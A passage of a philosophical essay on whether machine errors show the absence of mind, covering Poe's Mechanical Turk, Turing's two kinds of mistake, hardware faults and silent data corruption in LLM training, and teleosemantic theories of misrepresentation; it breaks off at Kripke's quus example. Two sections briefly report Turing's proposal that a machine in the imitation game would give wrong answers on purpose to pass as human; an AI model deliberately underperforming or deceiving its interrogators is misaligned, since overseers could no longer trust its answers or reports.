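# Whether a machine's errors or unpredictability show that it lacks a mind

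## The argument from error and the distinctions it needs

Part of the dispute over whether machines can think concerns mistakes. People misremember, miscalculate and form opinions on thin evidence, whereas a pocket calculator is usually thought to return the right sum every time. Some writers have concluded that error and thought go together, and that machines have no minds because they never make mistakes. Others observe that machines do make mistakes, sometimes absurd ones, and argue that these show a lack of any understanding. Both arguments depend on the words "error" and "machine", each of which can refer to several things.

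The first argument is roughly that a machine cannot err because it never judges, and that it therefore does not think. Someone who judges a witness or chooses a chess move has to weigh conflicting considerations, interpret ambiguous evidence, and settle on an answer before the matter is certain, so the answer may be wrong. On this view, a machine only executes steps, each of which follows from the last by a rule that somebody else laid down, and no step leaves room for error.

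Several writers support the part of this argument that concerns people. The physician and essayist Lewis Thomas wrote that "Mistakes are at the very base of human thought", in a passage that The Marginalian (2023) reprints. The Ditchley Foundation's *On the Usefulness of Biology* contrasts the beetle, which is flawless at its one task of producing more beetles, with people, who are good at little except language and tend to get things wrong when they use it. Kathryn Schulz, whom Slashdot quotes, traces human error to inductive reasoning, which lets people form beliefs almost instantly but makes those beliefs only probably true. These views are compatible with thinking that machines err too. Thomas himself held that people had built computers with "the same property of error" as the brain.

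In *Can Machines Think?*, Mays quotes the computing pioneer Douglas Hartree, who wrote that the designer and the operator do all the thinking beforehand and that "all the machine can do is to follow these instructions exactly". Philosophy News reports that the philosopher Alva Noë has recently gone further, claiming that computers "don't actually do anything".

In an unsigned essay in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that a mind had to be at work in the Turk, a robed figure at a cabinet that toured Europe and America playing chess against all comers. Poe noticed that the Turk took irregular amounts of time over its moves and sometimes lost. He reasoned that a "pure machine" would always win, because whoever had found the principle for winning one game need only extend it to win them all, and no inventor would stop short of that. He also denied that the Turk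 was like the calculating machine Charles Babbage had designed. In a passage that History of Information reproduces, he argued that no step in chess is certain after the first few moves and that everything depends on "the variable judgment of the players".

Poe was right that a human player sat inside the Mechanical Turk's cabinet, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*, though he had the details of the trick wrong. His premise that a true machine would always win was also wrong, because when two chess-playing machines play each other, one of them loses unless they draw.

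People with power over others have also believed that computers are error-free. McCarty (2024), in *the infallible computer*, recounts that between 1999 and 2015 British courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, who ran local post offices, of theft, fraud and false accounting based on faulty data from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. He takes his figures from Wikipedia. He also paraphrases from memory a radio interview in which a Post Office manager explained that he had never thought to look at Horizon because computers don't make mistakes.

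The argument from error holds that a machine has no mind if it produces a fluent falsehood or fails at something a child can do, on the assumption that a mind would not make such a mistake. The mathematician Alan Turing answered a formal version of this argument in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). For any given question-answering machine, one can construct a question about machines that it must answer wrongly or not at all, and critics took this to be a limitation that the human intellect does not share. Turing replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of it, and that people give too many wrong answers themselves to take much pleasure in the machine's.

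### Three readings of the first argument

If the argument assumes that whatever errs thinks, it fails, because a stopped clock is almost always wrong and nobody credits it with thought. Even if the assumption were true and machines never erred, it would not follow that machines don't think, just as a cat's failure to bark doesn't show that it isn't an animal, even though whatever barks is one.

A defender might answer that the clock makes no mistake and merely misleads whoever looks at it. That seems fair, but the defender then has to explain how a thinker's mistake differs from a plain failure. If the explanation is that mistakes are what thinkers make, we have to know whether a machine thinks before we can say whether it errs, so error can't be evidence about whether it thinks. The sections on hardware faults and on when a failure counts as a thinker's mistake test this reading.

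"Whatever thinks errs" is a better premise. Together with the premise that machines never err, it validly implies that machines do not think. The argument then depends on whether both premises are true. The first must mean that whatever thinks is liable to err, not that it has actually erred, since a pupil who gets every sum right in a test was presumably thinking. Schulz gives the best available reason to accept it, which is that a thinker has to draw conclusions from evidence that leaves more than one answer open, and will sometimes pick the wrong one.

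But this reason applies to anything that draws conclusions from incomplete evidence, including a machine, so the strongest support for the first premise counts against the second. Turing himself had accepted something close to the first premise. He told the London Mathematical Society in a 1947 lecture, cited in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*: "If a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". This counts only against a machine that is expected never to fail. The section on jumping to conclusions examines the first premise, the section on hardware faults examines the second, and the section on fixed rules examines the idea behind both, that executing a rule leaves no room for judgment.

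On the third reading error is only evidence of thought. This is the modest version, and probably the one that most people have in mind. It also has an exact form. An observed error *E* favours the hypothesis of a mind over the hypothesis of no mind just when

P(*E* | mind) > P(*E* | no mind),

that is, when the error is more probable if there is a mind at work than if there is none. Poe's inference from the lost games was of this kind. He took the chance of a defeat to be zero for a machine and appreciable for a man, and on those figures one defeat settles the matter. Give the machine a realistic chance of losing, and a defeat is weak evidence or none.

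The reverse argument makes the same kind of claim with the inequality reversed. Both arguments can be right about different errors, but not about the same one. A report that a machine made a mistake is therefore almost useless here unless it includes which mistake the machine made and under what conditions. The section on the pattern of a machine's errors tests this reading together with the reverse argument. The section on how computers and brains become unpredictable tests a similar reading, with unpredictability in place of error.

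### Turing's two kinds of mistake

In the same 1950 paper, Turing used the imitation game to discuss the claim that "machines cannot make mistakes". In the original form of the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part. Turing proposed to replace the question of whether machines can think with the question of whether some imaginable computer would do well at this game.

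Turing first responded to the claim that machines cannot make mistakes by asking, "Are they any the worse for that?" He was in effect challenging the premise that whatever thinks makes mistakes. If a machine never made mistakes, it is hard to see why that should count as a defect in its thinking. Turing then read the claim more sympathetically, as meaning that the interrogator could identify the machine by its extreme accuracy in arithmetic. He replied that a machine built for the imitation game would give wrong answers on purpose (the section on patterns of error returns to this).

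The critic's position has a further weakness. Turing remarked that a man pretending to be a machine in the game would give himself away by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, and nobody would infer from this that the man could not think. An interrogator may likewise identify a machine by its accuracy at sums, but he cannot conclude that it is not thinking unless he has already decided that only human-like performance counts.

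Turing thought even this treatment was not sympathetic enough, and he concluded that the criticism confuses two kinds of mistake. Errors of functioning occur when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. Errors of conclusion can occur only when the machine's output has a meaning, as equations and English sentences do. The machine makes such an error whenever it types a false proposition.

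A shopkeeper has two adding machines. In one, a gear has lost a tooth and no longer carries from the units to the tens, so 7 + 5 comes out as 2. This is an error of functioning, and because the shopkeeper reads the display as a sum, it also produces an error of conclusion. An error of functioning doesn't always have this effect, since the broken machine still gives 5 for 2 + 3, which involves no carrying. The other machine works perfectly. The shopkeeper wants to know how many melons he has in two crates and enters 7 and 5, but the second crate holds 6. The machine adds correctly and shows 12, but there are 13 melons, so the answer to his question is false.

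One may object that the second mistake was the shopkeeper's, since 12 was the correct sum and became an error only when he took it for a count of melons. Turing's own example avoids this difficulty. He wrote that a machine might have some method for drawing conclusions by scientific induction, and that such a method must be expected "to lead occasionally to erroneous results". Such a machine can reach a false conclusion even when every premise is true and every part works properly, for the same reason people do.

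One real case falls somewhere between the melon and induction examples. McCarty recounts that in October 1960, warning software at the North American air defence command mistook a rising moon for Soviet missiles. He quotes the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued in 1985 that even reliable computers would not always do the correct thing, because they act on models of the world and a useful model has to leave things out.

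Turing traced the conviction that machines cannot err to philosophers' habit of ignoring breakdowns and so discussing "abstract machines". An abstract machine is a mathematical fiction, a complete specification of which state follows which. It cannot malfunction, by definition, because a device that departed from the specification would not be that machine. Physical machines can malfunction because parts such as gears and valves fail. So "machines can never make mistakes" is true only of errors of functioning in abstract machines. Both kinds of machine can make errors of conclusion, for example by typing nothing but "0 = 1" for ever.

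The AI researcher Marvin Minsky later found much the same mistake in Poe. His chapter *Must Machines Be Logical?* describes it as a confusion between how a machine works inside and how it behaves. Designers can describe every part of a machine in neat logical terms, yet the machine may still reason badly, because logical language can also describe illogical reasoning.

Mays held that it makes no sense to say that machines make mistakes, because "make mistakes" is one of the psychological expressions that have a meaning only by reference to private experience. On this view a machine is free of error in the way a stone is. That rescues the premise that machines never err, but the premise now depends on machines having no inner life, so it can hardly help to prove that they lack one. Mays also argued that how a result comes about matters more than the result. A man who picks the Derby winner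 by sticking a pin in the racing page has not exercised judgment. This is a good point, but by the same reasoning a wrong answer does not establish the absence of thought.

Attempts to prove that machines cannot err continued nonetheless. *The Abilities of Machines* (1981), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Rochester, examined several such arguments by well-known philosophers and one by its own author, and concluded that all of them failed.

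### Reliability, determinism, randomness and unpredictability

Being error-free, being rigid and being predictable are separate properties, though people often confuse them when they talk about machines. Reliability is how often a system does what it is supposed to do. A car that starts on 99 mornings out of 100 is 99 percent reliable.

A system is deterministic if its present state and inputs fix its next state. In a musical box, the position of the cylinder determines the next note. Turing gave the simple example of a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone holds it with a lever. A table with three positions for the wheel and two for the lever describes everything the machine can do.

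Randomness is variation that a system's earlier state and inputs do not determine. For example, many household smoke alarms contain radioactive americium, and on the standard understanding of quantum physics, nothing determines in advance when a particular atom will decay. Unpredictability, by contrast, is an observer's inability to work out beforehand what a system will do. A listener cannot guess the next song on a shuffled playlist, although the software usually computes the order by a fixed rule from a starting number. Such variation, which only looks random, is called pseudo-randomness.

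Almost any of these properties can occur without the others. A musical box with a bent pin plays the same wrong note on every turn, so it is deterministic and perfectly predictable but unreliable. The playlist is deterministic and does exactly what its makers intended, yet it surprises the listener. The smoke alarm depends on random events but is reliable, because so many atoms decay each second that their total effect hardly varies. These cases are hard to tell apart by observation. Turing noted that one cannot normally discover by observing a computer whether it contains a random element, since a machine that makes its choices by the successive digits of π would look much the same.

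Poe's argument from the Turk's irregular timing is mistaken, because even a wholly deterministic chess program will move at irregular intervals, taking longer over a hard position than over an easy one.

The same distinctions help with a more romantic version of the argument, which Minsky discussed in *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982). He complained that people ask how computers could make mistakes as though the ability to err were "some precious gift". He attributed this to a belief that creativity depends on an element of chance that no well-defined machine can contain. He replied first that machines can simulate random behaviour as well as anyone could want. A critic who is not satisfied with simulated randomness can connect the computer to a source of physical noise. Minsky's second, more fundamental reply was that chance does not explain the consistency and coherence of what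 creative people produce.

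## Hardware faults, overheating and genetic defects

Real computers break down, sometimes in ways that nobody notices for weeks, which is an obvious objection to the claim that machines never err. Turing called such breakdowns "errors of functioning". People also have physical faults and go on thinking, so critics of the argument from error conclude that working reliably has nothing to do with having a mind. The strength of this rebuttal depends on what the faults are like, including how they arise and how common they are.

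### How a stored number changes

A computer stores numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1. In DRAM, the usual kind of main memory, a bit is a small electric charge in a cell. The circuits that read the cell treat a charge above a certain level as one value and a charge below it as the other. Turing remarked that machines which jump cleanly from one definite state to another do not strictly exist, because "everything really moves continuously". A light switch passes through positions between on and off, but we ignore them for convenience. The charge in a memory cell can also take intermediate values, and a fault can push it past the level that separates 0 from 1.

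Suppose the shopkeeper's computer holds the number of melons in stock, 13, in eight bits. From left to right the bits are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1:

00001101 = 8 + 4 + 1 = 13

If the bit worth 64 flips from 0 to 1, the cells now hold

01001101 = 64 + 8 + 4 + 1 = 77

If a hardware fault flips one bit in a shopkeeper's record of 13 melons, the recorded number can become 77, and any program that uses it will calculate correctly from the wrong number. If the rightmost bit flips instead, 13 becomes 12, and the shopkeeper may never notice.

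Cosmic rays produce showers of particles in the atmosphere, and a particle that hits a chip can release enough charge in the silicon to flip the bit stored in a memory cell. Engineers call this a soft error. It does no lasting damage, and the cell works normally once the computer writes the right value back. A hard error comes from a physical defect, such as a cell that leaks its charge too quickly or sticks at one value, and it tends to recur whenever the computer uses that cell.

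Most servers use error-correcting codes to deal with flipped bits. The basic idea is to add a check bit that makes the total number of 1s even. The melon count 00001101 contains three 1s, so its check bit is 1, which brings the total to four. The flip to 01001101 raises the total to five, which is odd, so the hardware can detect that a bit has changed, but not which one. Practical codes make several such checks on overlapping groups of bits, and the combination of failed checks identifies the wrong bit, which the hardware can then flip back. A common type of code can correct one wrong bit in a word of memory, but if two are wrong, it can only detect the error.

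Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, counted memory errors in most of Google's servers from January 2006 to June 2008. Each year, about a third of the machines and over 8 percent of the memory modules had at least one error that the hardware corrected. About 1.3 percent of machines a year had an error that the hardware could detect but not correct. Google considered even one such error serious enough to shut down the machine and replace the module.

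More than 94 percent of the errors came from the worst fifth of the modules that had any. A module with one error was 13 to 228 times more likely than an error-free module to have another in the same month. Cosmic rays strike at random and would not keep hitting the same modules, so Schroeder and colleagues concluded that physical defects probably caused a large share of the errors. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed soft errors. The inference is indirect, because the monitoring equipment could not reliably distinguish soft errors from hard ones, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

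### What heat does

Heat makes memory cells leak charge faster, which makes flipped bits more likely. It also tends to slow the transistors in a processor. If a signal then arrives after the clock tick when the next circuit reads its input, that circuit uses the old value and the calculation goes wrong.

In Google's data centres, however, heat mattered less than engineers had expected. Schroeder and colleagues found that a 20°C rise went with at least a doubling in the rate of corrected errors. But a busy computer runs hotter than an idle one, and it also uses its defective cells more often. Temperature had no effect among equally busy machines, while busier machines had two to three times as many errors as less busy ones at the same temperature. The finding applies only to the temperature range in working data centres, and laboratories use much greater heat to provoke memory errors.

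Meta's engineers noticed another effect of heat while training their largest Llama 3 large language model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Training speed varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day, because the middle of the day was hotter and the GPUs, the processors that do most of the calculation, automatically adjust their voltage and speed according to conditions. A chip that slows down in this way still gives the same answers, but takes longer to produce them.

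### Wrong answers without warning

A crash is easy to notice, but a hardware fault can also make a processor produce incorrect results with no sign from the hardware that anything is wrong. Engineers call this silent data corruption (*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, 2026).

One such case, from Facebook, appears in *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), a blog post about two papers on the subject. A program that decompressed files was losing some of them. Engineers eventually traced the losses to core 59 of one processor (a core is one of a processor's independent calculating units). When this core calculated the whole-number part of 1.1 to the power of 53, which is 156, it always returned 0. For 1.1 to the power of 52 it correctly returned 142. The program used this calculation to work out a file's size, and when the result was 0 it did not write the file to the database. The machine's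 logs showed no errors, and it had no other symptom of failure.

Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) reported similar faults in Google's servers in *Cores that don't count*. They called the cores responsible "mercurial" and estimated that there were a few per several thousand machines, but did not give exact rates for business reasons. They discovered the problem after a harmless change to some shared software made servers use certain rare instructions more heavily, and a few machines began to return wrong answers. One core encrypted data wrongly but made the matching error when it decrypted them. A test that encrypted and decrypted a message on that core therefore returned the original message, even though decrypting it on any other core produced gibberish.

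Some of Google's defective cores made errors only when their speed or temperature changed, according to a news report by John Markoff quoted in a reader's comment on *Unreliability At Scale*. Heat can therefore expose an existing defect, even if it causes few errors in sound hardware.

Training an LLM keeps thousands of processors working in step for weeks, and the failure of one can stop them all. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or about one every three hours. It attributes about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions, faults in the GPUs' main memory caused 72, and silent data corruption caused only six. Automatic systems handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required substantial manual intervention.

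*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent measurements. A recurring training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware again accounted for 78 percent. Numerical errors and silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, all of which the engineers traced to seven computers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) out of the model's 2 trillion had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. To find faulty computers, the engineers ran an identical stretch of training repeatedly and looked for machines whose results differed.

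The rise from six cases to 37 does not measure how much worse the hardware had become, because the later category also includes other numerical errors and the later job was larger. Both counts also leave out any corruption that nobody noticed. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* cites reports that silent corruption turned up every week or two while Google was training its Gemini models.

Error-correcting codes do not catch every hardware fault, since a processor can calculate a wrong result and then store it correctly. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) names ageing parts and manufacturing defects among the causes. It describes an experiment in which researchers introduced intermittent faults while training small language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They found that a fault in one place could do real damage to the whole training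 run, depending on which bit it changed and at what stage of the calculation.

Henry Schaffer (2024), in *human error & the infallible computer*, replied to McCarty that hardware certainly can make mistakes, but that the trouble with Horizon, the system behind the Post Office convictions, seemed to lie in its software, and that people were to blame for it. A processor can carry out every instruction in a faulty program exactly and still produce a false shortfall in a subpostmaster's accounts. This is an error of conclusion without any error of functioning in Turing's narrow sense, so running the same program on new computers would not have corrected the accounts.

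### How spare parts make a system reliable

*The Stability of Biological Systems* reports that the mathematician John von Neumann used to ask how he could still think, speak and walk after three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee, which he knew were enough to change the thresholds of his neurons. He also asked more generally how unreliable parts can make up a reliable whole. He gave an answer in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures he delivered in 1952 and published in 1956. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" that a design should allow for from the start. One of his methods was to have several units do the same job and take a majority vote.

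Suppose three units each calculate the same bit. Each is wrong with probability *p*, and whether one fails has no bearing on whether the others do. A voting circuit then passes on the value that at least two of them give. If the voting circuit never fails, the system is wrong only when two or three units are wrong. The probability that exactly two are wrong is 3*p*²(1 − *p*), because any one of the three may be the unit that is right, and the probability that all three are wrong is *p*³. Adding these gives

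P(system fails) = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each of the three units fails once in a hundred times (*p* = 0.01), this comes to 0.0003 − 0.000002 = 0.000298, so the system fails about three times in ten thousand.

Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962) pointed out in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* that voting brings no improvement when each unit works less than half the time. If each unit's probability of failure, *p*, is 0.6, the formula gives a failure rate of 0.648, which is higher than a single unit's.

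Lyons and Vanderkulk also showed that reliability depends on where the votes take place. Their example is a computer that must run without repair for the average time such a computer lasts before failing. If failures are equally likely at any time, it has about a 37 percent chance of succeeding. Three complete computers with one vote at the end do worse, at about 31 percent by the same formula. But if the designer divides the computer into 60 modules, triples each one and takes a vote after every module, the chance rises to 95 percent, because two failures now spoil the result only if they occur in copies of the same module. Real voting circuits also fail, which limits how many modules are useful. With voting circuits that work 99.9 percent of the time, they calculated that the best number was about 1,000, beyond which the additional voters reduce reliability.

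The assumption that failures are independent also matters, because three copies of Horizon working from the same records would have produced the same false balance.

Large training jobs use spare capacity without voting. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that with 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes. Restarting all the GPUs takes up to 10 minutes, which leaves about 44 percent of the time for training. They divided the GPUs into groups so that the other groups could keep training while one recovered, which raised training time to 80 percent.

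Using redundant circuits to make a machine more reliable neither makes it think nor stops it from thinking. A voting circuit compares three signals and passes on the most common one, and it would work the same way if the signals came from three float switches in a water tank. If a machine with one unreliable adding circuit had a mind, it would be strange to hold that it lost it when an engineer installed two more adding circuits and a voting circuit.

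### Physical faults in people

Delirium disturbs the brain much more seriously than von Neumann's whiskey did. It affects attention and awareness, comes on over hours or days, and can accompany a high fever or a severe infection, especially in older people. A delirious patient may lose track of what he is saying mid-sentence, forget where he is or see insects on a bare wall. But he is still thinking, and often he is anxiously trying to make sense of what he sees. Many patients recover their usual clarity as the illness passes.

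Ordinary hot weather is a milder case. A pupil who takes an exam in a stifling room may work more slowly or carelessly than usual and get a lower mark. Nobody would say that the pupil had stopped thinking, or that the correct answers were less the pupil's own work.

Phenylketonuria is an inherited condition in which variants of a single gene leave the body unable to break down enough phenylalanine, a component of most proteins. If a baby with the condition has an ordinary diet, phenylalanine builds up in the blood and harms the developing brain, often causing severe intellectual disability. Many countries therefore test newborns for it. Children who start a low-phenylalanine diet in the first weeks of life, and keep to it, usually grow up with intelligence in the normal range, although the diet doesn't change their genes. People with phenylketonuria think, whether or not they were treated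 early. The condition can affect how easily they learn or concentrate, but this is no reason to regard their thoughts as less real than anyone else's.

Such a gene variant somewhat resembles a manufacturing defect in a processor. Core 59 gave a wrong answer only for certain numbers, and phenylketonuria causes harm only when the diet contains more phenylalanine than the body can handle. But engineers can compare a chip with its specification. Since nobody wrote one for human beings, calling a bodily difference a defect requires some other account of what the part is for, which philosophers call its proper function.

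### Faults and mistakes

The rebuttal to the argument from error can now be set out in three steps.

1. Physical machines fail, and their failures sometimes produce false answers. Core 59 returned 0 when the right answer was 156. So it is false, without further qualification, that machines never err.
2. People think during a fever, in an overheated examination room and with inherited conditions that affect the brain. So a thinker need not function reliably.
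3. A good water pump may run for ten years without a fault, and it does not think. So reliable functioning is not enough for thinking.

The second step also counters the opposite argument, that a computer cannot have a mind because it breaks down. Breakdowns would count against a mind only if minds required reliable hardware, and human minds exist without it.

The best reply is to distinguish the mistakes a thinker makes from the faults that happen to it. Suppose a woman has a stroke while giving a driver directions and can no longer find the word "left". This is a fault, because she has not misjudged the route. She would have made a mistake if she had confused two churches and confidently sent the driver the wrong way. People who say that thinkers err mean misjudgments like this one. Their claim that machines never err should be taken to mean that machines never misjudge anything, which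 flipped bits cannot refute.

This seems right about most of the hardware evidence. Core 59 did not return 0 by weighing the reasons for 0 and for 156 and choosing the wrong answer. The comparison of probabilities in the previous section leads to the same conclusion. A cosmic ray is just as likely to strike a memory cell in a computer with a mind as in one without, so the flipped bit isn't evidence either way.

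The argument from error owes much of its appeal to the popular but false belief that computers always get the right answer. A defender of the argument who gives this reply can no longer point to the accuracy of calculators and must show instead that machines make no judgements, or at least no mistaken ones.

Faults and mistakes can also occur together. Fever may cause a patient to believe there are insects on the wall, but the belief is still his and still mistaken, and he may act on it sensibly by asking a nurse to move his bed. At Facebook, a faulty core supplied a file size of zero, and sound software then treated the file as empty. Similarly, Turing thought that if a machine gave wrong answers on purpose in the imitation game, a mechanical fault in it would probably show up as a poor choice of which mistake to make.

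A defender will say that the patient was mistaken and the software was not, because only the patient judged anything. That may be so, but an engineer could not establish it by examining the core, since in both cases a physical fault led to a false result and to actions based on it. The rebuttal therefore shows that reliability is not a sound test of whether something thinks, but it does not refute the claim that thinkers make mistakes of judgement and machines do not. That claim depends on what makes a failure a mistake.

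## When a failure counts as a thinker's mistake

To fail is to fall short of a standard, and a failure can be a thing's own mistake only if the standard applies to the thing itself. A rock that rolls down a hill and lands in a stream has not made a mistake. If a farmer pushed it, hoping to plug a gap in a wall, the failure was the farmer's, because the standard comes from the farmer's plan.

A thermostat is a harder case. Suppose an old thermostat reads 20 degrees when the room is at 15, so the heating stays off. Inside it, a metal coil bends as it warms and moves a pointer. The coil follows the laws of physics, since at its age and temperature it can only bend that far. Yet anyone who checks the pointer against a good thermometer will call the thermostat wrong, and nobody would say that of the rock.

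The wrong reading could have two causes. The coil may have aged, so that the pointer always stands five degrees too high. Or the coil may be sound, but somebody has put a lamp under it, so the air around it is at 20 degrees while the rest of the room is cooler. In Turing's terms, the aged coil is an error of functioning that leads to an error of conclusion, while the lamp causes an error of conclusion in a device that works properly.

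### What a part is for

A thermostat can be wrong even when it does what thermostats usually do. If the factory had fitted bad coils to every thermostat it ever made, all of them would read five degrees high and be wrong. Similarly, the philosopher Ruth Millikan pointed out that very few sperm cells fertilise an egg, although that is what they are for.

In Millikan's own account, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), a thing's proper function depends on its history. The proper function of a heart is to pump blood, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping having helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. Hearts also thump, but thumping is not their proper function because the noise did not help animals leave more descendants. A malformed heart that has never pumped still has the function of pumping, since it comes from the same line of hearts as a healthy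 one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* quotes Karen Neander's more exact definition. An organ's proper function is to do whatever organs of its type did that contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that organ. On this definition, a pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. An inherited condition can also be a defect, even though nobody wrote a specification for the human body.

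A definition of function has to refer to selection, because a looser appeal to causes counts some effects as functions when they aren't. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is whatever effect explains why it is there. But suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip is there because it conducts electricity, so Wright's account wrongly makes conducting electricity its function. Later accounts avoid this result by requiring a process of selection. Some count only recent selection, which explains why a penguin's flippers are no longer for flying.

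The thermostat's history is its design. Its makers used a coil because coils of that kind follow the temperature, so following the temperature is what the coil is for, even when it is worn. Oddly, though, an exact duplicate of the thermostat that came together by chance in a scrapyard would have no such history, so it would not be wrong if it read 20 degrees when the temperature was 15. Philosophers have raised the same objection about people by imagining a freak accident that produces a living duplicate of somebody. On a strictly historical theory, the duplicate's heart is not for anything. Millikan accepts this conclusion, though many readers have found it hard to believe.

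Proper function explains how a thing can fail by a standard that applies to it, which the rock could not do. It does not yet explain mistakes, because a malformed heart fails to pump without getting anything wrong. The standard also has little normative force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these theorists regard statements of function as descriptions, which imply nothing about what should happen. For example, a landmine that fails to explode has malfunctioned, but it does not follow that it should have exploded.

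### A state that stands for something false

Unlike a heart, the thermostat has a state that stands for something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of glimpsing some crumpled paper blowing down the street and taking it for a cat. A state in your head is aimed at the paper and represents it as a cat. The state misrepresents because the paper is not a cat. Similarly, the position of the thermostat's pointer is aimed at the temperature of the room and represents it as 20 degrees. Many philosophers hold that nothing can represent unless it can also misrepresent.

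In "Misrepresentation" (1986), Fred Dretske tried to explain how a physical state could misrepresent something. He began with natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire. In this sense a sign cannot be false. If a short circuit rings a doorbell, the ring does not mean that someone is at the door, whatever it usually means. Likewise, if the worn thermostat's pointer is at 20 when the room is at 15, its position means, if anything, that the room is at 15.

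Dretske therefore added functional meaning, which is what a sign has the function of indicating. As Feser (2010) explains, we ordinarily take even a faulty doorbell's ring to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. But we gave the bell that function, so it does not show how a state could have meaning independently of anyone's purposes. Dretske looked for natural functions instead, and Feser cites his example of marine bacteria. In northern waters, these bacteria carry internal magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field, which slopes downwards towards the north. The magnets guide them down, away from surface water whose oxygen would kill them. A bar magnet held above the water will guide them up into the oxygen, and they will die.

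The magnets gave the bacteria a false signal if their function is to indicate where the safe water is. But if their function is only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the signal was correct and the bacteria were just unlucky. A frog that snaps at a lead pellet raises the same problem, because cells in its eye respond to small dark moving things, and in a pond most of those are insects. The table lists possible meanings of the frog's signal and the thermostat's reading, and shows whether the signal or reading would be true under each one.

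| What the frog's signal means | With a pellet | What a reading of 20 means | With the lamp | With the worn coil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is food | False | The room is at 20 degrees | False | False |
| There is a small dark moving thing | True | The air at the coil is at 20 degrees | True | False |
| There is food, or a pellet, or anything else that sets off the signal | True | Some condition or other has brought the pointer to 20 | True | True |

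The last row illustrates the disjunction problem. If we may always add another "or" to what a state means, the state will never be false, and the frog and the thermostat both become trivially infallible.

Neander defended the middle row in "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995). An eye that responds to a small dark moving pellet does what such eyes did for the frog's ancestors, so its signal is not false. It would misrepresent if damage made it respond to something large and still. Millikan defends the top row, because she considers the part of the system that uses the signal as well as the part that produces it. *Teleosemantics* applies her approach to vervet monkeys, which run into trees at one alarm call and look up at another. Each call means the danger that the listeners' response helps them survive, so the first means a leopard and the second an eagle. Similarly, snapping and swallowing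 helped ancestral frogs only when they caught food, so on Millikan's account the signal means food and is false when a pellet triggers it.

Her approach gives the right answer about the lamp, because the household uses the thermostat to decide when to heat the room and has no interest in the air beside the coil. It is less obvious that anything makes one row correct in the frog's case. Daniel Dennett has argued that nothing does, and that when two accounts of what a state is for fit the history equally well, there is no further fact about which is true.

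Dretske hoped that learning would supply the missing fact. An animal that learns to recognise food by sight, smell and sound, and can always learn another sign of it, has an internal state with many possible causes. The food is what those causes have in common, so the state comes to mean food. Jerry Fodor objected that this makes error possible only after the learning has finished, and that learning has no clear end point. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, a doctoral dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, also concluded that appealing to learning does not explain how misrepresentation is possible.

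Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, raised a different difficulty, which is that theories like Dretske's and Millikan's have trouble allowing for an error that never varies, because they tie what a state represents to what it tracks. Perhaps nothing in the world has the colours we see, for example, in which case our experiences of colour are all wrong in the same way. Similarly, if a species had an organ for sensing warmth that had always been in its "20" state when the surroundings were at 15, these theories would suggest that the state means 15. We can call the thermostat wrong by pointing to the numbers on its dial, but only because somebody painted them there.

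### Which rule a machine follows

Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked in sections 193 and 194 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that we talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it. We treat the machine like a drawing of a mechanism, from which we can work out every position of every part, and we forget that real parts may bend, break off or melt.

Saul Kripke developed this point in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The thermostat with the worn coil shows five degrees above room temperature throughout its range. We would normally say that it is meant to show room temperature and has a fault. But it would behave the same way if it were a sound device for showing five degrees above room temperature. Its physical dispositions, meaning everything it would do in any circumstances, are the same on both descriptions. These dispositions include its breakdowns,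 such as the coil sagging and the pointer dropping in a house fire. If dispositions alone settled which function a machine computes, every breakdown would be part of the function, and no machine could ever malfunction.

Counting only what the thermostat does under normal conditions would exclude the fire, but we can't say which conditions are normal until we know what the thermostat is for. Kripke concluded that malfunctioning is "not a property of the machine itself as a physical object", because it depends on what the designer intended. A designer who wanted the coil to sag in a fire, perhaps to set off an alarm, would call the same event a success.

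It might seem to follow that people have a standard of correctness within them and machines do not. Kripke's book, however, presses the same doubt about people. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his example in detail. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant a different operation, "quus", which Kripke defines as follows:

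*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57,

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise.

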